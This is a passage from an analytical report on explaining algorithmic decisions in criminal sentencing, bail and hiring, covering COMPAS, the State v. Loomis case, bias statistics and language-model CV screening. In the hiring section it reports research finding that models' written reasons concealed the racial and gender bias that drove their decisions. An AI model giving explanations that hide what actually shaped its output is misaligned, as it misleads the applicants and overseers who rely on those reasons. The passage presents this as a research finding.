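4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
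5. its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to reconcile with one use the court allows, which is to identify low-risk offenders who are bound for prison and give them an alternative. If two people are both bound for prison and only the one with the low score avoids it, the other goes to prison partly because of his score.

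The court found that the judge had given Loomis's scores little or no weight, relying on the judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. That statement is a counterfactual explanation of his decision, but nobody can test it, and he may have been sincere but mistaken. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns of anchoring, the tendency to let an available figure influence a later judgement even when it is weak evidence. A high score could lead a judge to add a year to a sentence without noticing the score's influence.

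Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that it is wrong to ask whether the score was determinative. That seems right, because a score can add a year to a sentence even when the judge would have chosen prison anyway. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to set a firmer limit by allowing judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it, though a defendant would still have only the judge's word for whether the judge had relied on it.

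The *Harvard Law Review* comment makes three objections to the warnings. The warnings encourage scepticism without indicating how strong the criticisms are, so judges can't know how far to discount a score. Judges can't work this out for themselves, because the method is secret and most judges wouldn't understand it. They are also under pressure to use these tools, because professional bodies recommend them and some states require them. The comment would prefer courts to exclude tools with secret methods, or to limit their use until more studies are available.

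Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, partly supported the second objection. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. This would at least show a higher court what the judge had understood, though it would take time and wouldn't supply the missing information.

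### Later rulings on disclosure

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. Brenner et al. (2020) reported that more than 20 states were using an algorithm to estimate the risk of reoffending. Since then, courts have disagreed about how much defendants may see.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a man had a right to see his whole risk assessment, because he couldn't challenge its accuracy with only a summary of his scores. The ruling is consistent with Loomis's case, since Loomis had already seen his answers.

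In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York went further, ordering Northpointe to hand over the statistical models for two of its COMPAS scales and the data it had used to build them. Eight people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles had sued New York's parole board, objecting that it used COMPAS without knowing how the tool took account of their youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. At 26, he had a high score for violent felonies, and the board had refused him parole three times.

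Northpointe then tried to keep this material from the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, whose case for interpretable models came up earlier. She had publicly criticised COMPAS, and the company claimed that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". But the court found that her review was essential to the case and that the risk to Northpointe was minimal, because she had never worked for a competitor and would have to keep the material confidential.

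COMPAS was therefore less secret than it had seemed in Wisconsin. But the plaintiffs could not see the models, and they won this disclosure only through a federal lawsuit that began in 2018. The ruling dealt with the disclosure of evidence, not with whether the board could use COMPAS. Northpointe pointed out that seven of the eight plaintiffs had favourable scores when the board refused them parole, so even the full formula would not have explained most of the refusals. In *Makthepharak v. Kelly*, a 2025 case in Kansas, a prisoner likewise claims that the state's parole tools discriminate against young offenders.

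Courts have had the same dispute over software that produces evidence for trials. The program TrueAllele estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the program's maker to let defence experts examine the source code before the trial court decided whether the results were reliable enough to use. In 2022, New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele results even though the defence had not seen the code, largely because studies had tested how well the program worked.

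The Justice Speakers Institute, which publishes commentary on the courts, favours the second approach. It argues that source code doesn't show how a system performs in practice, and that defendants are owed independent validation instead. A 2016 New York case suggests they may need both validation and access to the code. A defence expert who read the code of another DNA program found that it discarded some data in a way its makers had not disclosed, which tests of overall accuracy had not revealed.

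In 2025, a US federal rules committee proposed holding machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. Such a rule would help more at trials than at sentencing, where the rules of evidence generally don't apply. Explaining an algorithm is even harder at bail hearings, because they may last only minutes. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI and Risk Assessment* (2025) asks whether it is feasible to disclose how an algorithm works at that stage. A tool with a short published formula would avoid the problem. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), the law professor Brandon Garrett recommends that governments use such "glass box" systems.

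### Four questions about COMPAS

The public debate about COMPAS has mixed several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Is an explanation of one person's score enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What are the inputs? | The questions and answers | Yes |
| How does COMPAS weigh them? | The formula, or new runs with altered answers | Only for that person's case |
| Do error rates differ by race? | Scores and later arrests for many people | No |
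| Would a simpler model predict as well? | A test of both models on the same people | No |

The inputs to Northpointe's risk scores are the least secret part of the tool, and they do not include race. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores are based mainly on criminal history, with limited use of facts that can change, such as drug use.

The question about race became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

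| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those not arrested again whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high rating. Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same for both groups, as the third row shows. Both were right about the figures. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the measures are linked by

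FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the share of a group arrested again. PPV, FPR and FNR are the percentages in the last three rows, in that order. If p differs between two groups, a model can't make all three of the others equal unless its predictions are perfect. For example, suppose PPV were 60 per cent and FNR 35 per cent for both groups in Broward County. FPR would still be 46 per cent for black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants.

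The formula doesn't determine which measure a fair tool should equalise. The figures also count arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could account for some of the difference in p. Nobody could discover any of this from one defendant's score. A judge could still use some of the figures. Being told that about four in ten people with this rating were not arrested again would be much more informative than a warning that some studies have raised questions.

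Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied the last question in 2018, using data on 7,214 defendants from the same county. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.4 per cent of them, and a simple statistical model using only age and the number of earlier convictions was right for 66.8 per cent. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for about 55 per cent. In her opinion on Loomis's case, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS.

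If this holds elsewhere, courts gain little accuracy from using a secret model. Replacing COMPAS with the two-fact model would let defendants see why their scores were high. It would also make the legal difficulty more obvious, since a judge would have to say openly that the defendant's age was one of the two reasons.

### What judges do with the scores

Field studies suggest that judges pay some attention to risk scores but often depart from them. Virginia designed a tool to find the 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders bound for prison or jail who were least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them other sentences. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending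 fell and no detectable drop in overall imprisonment.

One reason was that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, even though they had a high risk of reoffending. This leniency was a mistake as a prediction, but it followed a long legal tradition of blaming young people less. A judge who explains that she gave a 19-year-old a short sentence because of his youth has given a good legal reason for departing from the score.

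The best test of whether scores improve decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that uses nine facts and a published points table. For the risk of missing a hearing, for example, a pending charge and an earlier conviction each add one point, and a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two. A defendant with all three has four points, which puts him at level 4 of 6. He can work out from the table that he would have been at level 3 without the missed hearing, but still at level 4 without the pending charge.

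In the trial, the judge saw the assessment only in randomly selected cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) then found that it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. So a tool that anyone can follow in full did not lead to better decisions. The trial can't isolate the effect of the published points, because the judge saw either the whole assessment or none of it.

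A larger study supports the opposite conclusion about who should make the final decision. In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

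The two studies covered different places and tools, and both had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They still suggest that explanations could be useful when judges override an algorithm. If a judge has to state which fact the algorithm lacked each time she overrides it, a court can later check which kinds of reasons led to good decisions. The record needn't be long, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court cites a corrections department estimate that staff will disagree with a risk assessment in about 10 per cent of cases.

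### Whether people expect an AI adviser to justify itself

In Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, US residents read short descriptions of bail cases from Broward County. One group of 200 people assessed an AI program or a human who advised the judge, and another group of 194 assessed one who made the decision alone. Each person saw four human and four AI cases, and rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

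People rated the duty to justify the advice or decision highest for both humans and AI. They expected slightly less justification from AI advisers than from human ones, by 0.167 points, but there was no significant difference for decision-makers. They also thought humans had clearly more authority and skill for the task.

The survey shows that people don't excuse a bail program from giving reasons just because it is a machine. But each participant rated both humans and AI, which may have encouraged consistent answers, and the participants were younger and more liberal than the US population. They also only had to agree that the adviser "should justify their advice", which they might have taken to mean giving a list of weights, a record of past accuracy or a legal argument.

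### Systems that argue from statutes and precedents

Some AI systems produce legal arguments directly. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how a program can represent a precedent as three rules. One favours the first party, another favours the second, and the third states which of the first two rules prevails when they conflict.

Suppose, for example, that a court once released a woman who had missed a hearing but had a steady job and a relative who guaranteed that she would attend. A program could store the case like this:

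1. If the defendant has missed a hearing, detain.
2. If the defendant has a steady job and a guarantor, release.
3. Rule 2 prevails over rule 1.

If a new defendant has also missed a hearing but has a job and a guarantor, the program recommends release and cites the earlier case. It can add that the result would be the same if he were ten years older, so the judge can ignore his age. Prajescu and Confalonieri call this a semi-factual explanation. If he has also threatened a witness, the earlier case no longer determines the decision, because that court never weighed a threat against a job. The prosecutor can argue this in court without knowing statistics.

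*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps police forces check whether they may share data under EU rules. A user describes the situation on a form, and the program tests it against rules that the researchers wrote from the legislation. Some of these rules determine whether an article applies, others whether the situation complies with it, and others which exceptions take priority. The program cites the articles that support its answer. If facts are missing, the program prompts the user for the ones most likely to settle the question. If its rules contradict each other, it gives no answer and refers the conflict to an expert.

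Such systems avoid the problem Loomis had, because the reasons they give are the ones that produced the result. They also make mistakes easier to challenge, since a lawyer can argue that an article doesn't apply. Unlike COMPAS, which always returns a score, the police system can leave a case undecided, which is valuable when someone's liberty is at stake.

People first have to translate the law into rules, which is difficult. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that representing past cases formally is complex, and list testing in real courts as an open challenge. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues left out case law, partly because a line of decisions generally has no single authoritative wording. That is reasonable for data sharing, but bail and sentencing depend heavily on earlier decisions and on the judge's discretion.

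Statutes also contain conditions that no rule can check. A bail law may allow detention if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee. A program can state this rule correctly and cite the right article, but someone still has to decide whether this defendant poses such a risk. If the court takes that answer from a secret score, the argument will look complete even though the defendant can't examine the step that decided his case.

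## Explaining hiring decisions

Unlike a court, which has to give a defendant reasons, a private employer in the United States can usually reject an applicant without giving any. When software ranks the applications, even the employer may not know the reasons.

### Below the cut

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for an office job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 40, and managers interview eight people and hire one. The managers can tell the seven they rejected why they weren't hired. The recruiter could give a reason to the 32 applicants she read about but didn't send to interview. The remaining 560 get a standard email, and the recruiter couldn't explain their rejections because she never read their applications.

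Rejections of applicants outside the top 40 need explaining most. The recruiter or a manager may notice a mistake about someone in the top 40, but nobody can notice one about the applicant in 300th place. She also has nobody to whom she can explain an unusual career, so she lacks what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability. If many employers use the same supplier, the same mistake may affect her other applications too. Her rejection also depends partly on the other 599 applicants and on the recruiter having time to read only 40 applications.

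Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit is discussed below, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a US supplier. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he began to suspect that a program was rejecting him when a rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. The timing suggests automation but doesn't show which kind. A simple rule could have rejected him for lacking a required qualification, or a scheduled email could have delivered a decision that a person made on Friday.

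The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. But "human review" could mean reading an application or approving a list of 560 rejections with one click.

### Recruiters with good and bad advisers

A recruiter who trusts the ranking may pay little attention even to the applications she opens. Dell’Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to assess 44 applicants each for a software engineering job, and told them to consider only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer.

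He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI adviser that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their adviser was, and practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. They rated their confidence, and he combined these ratings with their decisions into a score from 1 to 10. The table is calculated from his regression results, which leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

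| Adviser | Right decisions | Score including confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Buijsman and others cite the experiment as showing that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect advisers. That is true of the averages, but the gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap in the score that includes confidence was at the edge of significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). As for effort, recruiters with the 85 per cent adviser spent about 11 seconds less on each application, but they didn't open significantly fewer sections of it.

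The difference in time fits the earlier account of when people check advice. If a right answer is worth 10 points, someone who blindly follows an adviser loses 2.5 points on average when the adviser is 75 per cent accurate and 1.5 when it is 85 per cent accurate. Someone who would give up 2 points to avoid reading carefully would therefore read in the first case but not in the second. Dell'Acqua similarly proves in a formal model that a more precise machine can lead to worse joint decisions because people stop making an effort. His proof assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but the real recruiters were right only 72 per cent of the time without help.

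Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. If recruiters had simply obeyed the better adviser, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. He would therefore take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the instructions described the better adviser in warmer words as well as with a higher number, so it is unclear what made people relax.

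On this task, a recruiter could have ignored her own impression of an applicant's mathematical ability. Few hiring decisions are like that, because an employer rarely has a test score to check the software against. A claim of 85 per cent accuracy may mean only that the software agrees with past recruiters. If the employer has tested the ranking against later job performance, the recruiter can ignore how the software calculates it, but she still has to consider facts that the software lacks, such as the reason for a career gap.

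She could also spend some of her time reading applications from below the cut. Suppose the employer mixed 20 of them, chosen at random, into her pile without showing their ranks. If she wanted to interview two of the 20, she might want to interview around 56 of the 560 below the cut. The estimate would be rough, but most employers today would have no estimate.

### Changing the name on a CV

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out matched applications under different names, and they now test language models the same way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. For each profile, the model had to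 answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows the results for three of the models, each tested on 24,024 pairs.

| Model | White minus Black "yes" rate, in points | Pairs where only the white name got a "yes" | Pairs where only the Black name got a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |

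GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to the later stages of training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their evidence of the earlier bias comes from a single model.

Other studies disagree on whether AI models favour women or men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), which tested models that rank CVs by how closely the text matches a job description, also found Black men worst off. According to the University of Washington's summary, those models favoured white-associated names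 85 per cent of the time and women's names only 11 per cent.

Bias seems to depend as much on the task as on the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model rated women as more qualified than men with the same CV and was more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that the direction of bias may depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites evidence that ChatGPT favoured whichever CV it read first, an effect unrelated to demographic groups. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions and vacancies rather than rely on a general finding about language models.

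Removing names from CVs doesn't stop models from inferring ethnicity or gender. The system in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal information before it scores a CV, but other details can still reveal who the applicant is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised CVs for the Singapore job market. A model could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped it infer gender.

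### Whether the written reasons reveal the bias

A language model's explanation of why it rejected a CV may not reveal prejudice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most direct test known. When the task included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had played a part. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often leave out a hint that determined their answer.

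Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons may amplify bias, although *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* treats such requests as a possible remedy.

A biased model could write acceptable reasons for its decisions. Suppose it rejects one CV with the explanation that the applicant "has never supervised staff", but advances an identical CV under another name with the explanation that the applicant "shows promise, although she has never supervised staff". Each explanation is accurate about the CV and cites a relevant fact. The model is unfair in how much weight it gives that fact, and nobody can see this without both explanations.

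Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found the models' internal patterns for race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent in every case. Applicants can ignore these patterns, but developers may find them more useful than anything the model writes about itself.

### How far people follow biased advice

If the software is biased, a fair recruiter might still correct it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, who each chose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified, so nearly everyone had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Participants received advice from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. The results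 below are for well-paid jobs.

| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the AI's bias a little when it was total, but reproduced it almost exactly when it was moderate. The moderate levels matter more in practice because Wilson and colleagues based them on the bias real models showed when ranking CVs. People who thought the advice was poor still changed their choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by up to 13 per cent, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

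The participants were members of the public who had one minute for each qualified candidate and no bonus for good choices. Experienced recruiters might do better, but hiring experience made no measurable difference within the sample. Participants saw recommendations without reasons, so whether an explanation would have helped is unknown.

It might not. The four candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and the bias existed only in the pattern of choices. A participant who picked either two white men or two Black men could truthfully point to their qualifications.

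### What a rejected applicant can use

An applicant may want to know why she failed, what to do next time, or whether the employer discriminated against her.

Reasons are most useful when the software has made a mistake of fact. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes, who has joined Mobley's lawsuit, received rejections saying she didn't meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. An applicant who meets the requirements can immediately tell that this reason is wrong.

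Recourse works for firm requirements, such as the forklift licence in the warehouse example. It is less reliable when applicants compete for limited places, and the next employer may have different requirements. An applicant also can't undo a two-year gap in her work history.

Discrimination is the hardest thing for a rejected applicant to prove from her own case. If changing the name on her application changes the result, she knows that the name made a difference, but not which group the model favours overall. In the name tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 Black-named profiles, and 953 of them, about four in ten, would have got a "yes" under a white name. But 443 of the rejected white-named profiles, nearly a quarter, would also have got a "yes" under a Black name. The model's preference for white names is visible only when the two counts are compared.

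Now suppose the software has no data on the protected trait. It rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and, for reasons unrelated to disability, half of the remaining applicants. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 have a disability, and 40 of those have such a gap because they were ill. Of the other 900, 90 have such a gap. The software advances 30 of the 100 disabled applicants (30 per cent) and 405 of the 900 others (45 per cent).

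Hiring software that rejects applicants for employment gaps can harm disabled people because they are more likely to have gaps. A perfect explanation of one disabled applicant's rejection wouldn't reveal this. She would learn that her gap was enough to reject her, and an applicant without a disability who had the same gap would get the same explanation. She can't test what would happen without her disability, because the software doesn't record it. Even the complete formula would show only a rule about gaps, because it doesn't include how common they are in each group.

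If she knows that illness often causes career gaps, the explanation can still help her work out what to suspect and help her lawyer decide which statistics to ask for.

### What audits add

An audit can compare selection rates across groups, which she can't do. Since 1978, US regulators have used the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio is 30/45, or 0.67, so the screen fails this test.

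Krishnan claims that comparing outcomes is enough to find discrimination, and for this screen it is. But the employer can't tell from the 0.67 figure which rule to change, and a court would want to know whether that rule is related to the job. An explanation of the model shows that the difference found in the audit comes from the gap, and the employer then has to justify considering gaps.

Audits can also miss racial gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo's output was "yes" for about 90 per cent of Black-named profiles and 92 per cent of white-named ones, a ratio of 0.98, so it would easily pass the four-fifths rule. A statistical test on ordinary applicants, who don't come in matched pairs, would need about 2,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Few employers get that many applicants for one type of job.

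GPT-5.4-mini has the opposite problem. Changing the applicant's name changed its answer in 1,775 pairs, or 7 per cent of the total, but its overall rates are practically equal across groups, so an audit of those rates would find no problem. Some of the reversals may be random, since models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. But an applicant whose rejection depended on her name, or on chance, still has a fair complaint that no comparison of groups would reveal. An auditor who swaps names in matched pairs can count the reversals in each direction.

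### Lawsuits against the suppliers

When statistics show that a hiring practice disadvantages a racial group, US law requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of them to private lawsuits and the states.

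The most important lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, but in July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

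On 22 June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of an expanded complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the surviving claims include one about "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, much like the rule in the example above. The judge also let people outside California sue under that state's discrimination law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs allege Workday designed, trained and ran the tools at its California headquarters, and that the scores and rejections therefore came from there. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

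Workday told ITPro that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The last point doesn't address the claim about proxies, since a rule about employment gaps can disadvantage disabled people without using any data on disability. The first two points resemble the German credit agency's argument that only the banks made decisions. A group lawsuit can force a supplier to disclose figures about many applicants, but Mobley has waited more than three years.

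In January 2026, two applicants made a more modest demand in a lawsuit against another supplier, Eightfold. They claimed that its scores, which rate how well a person suits a job, are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide.

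If the applicants win, people could check the record behind a score without first having to suspect discrimination. That would help someone like Hughes, but it would do much less for the disabled applicant with a career gap, whose record is correct.

### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies on audits. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify applicants in advance. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, two of the three grounds in Mobley's case. It also doesn't forbid employers from using a tool whose ratios show large disparities between groups.

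Few employers appear to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't say how many of the others broke the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" the decision. In December 2025, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints, which applicants can't make if they don't know that software ranked them.

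Illinois, California and Colorado have taken different approaches.

| Rule | What it offers an applicant | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a ban on AI with discriminatory effects or postcodes as a proxy for protected groups | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| California civil rights regulations | Four years of records, and a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias | Apply since 1 October 2025 |
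| California privacy regulations | Notice, and on request an explanation of the system's logic and its part in the result | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Notice, an account of an unfavourable decision, correction of data and human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's version replaces a broader 2024 law, which legislators postponed and then rewrote in May 2026, before it took effect. The older law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, whereas the new one focuses on informing individuals.

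California's privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiter reads only the top 40 of 600 applications ranked by software may argue that a person makes its decisions. That is a fair description for those 40 applicants, but the software's ranking decided the outcome for the other 560, whom the recruiter never considered.
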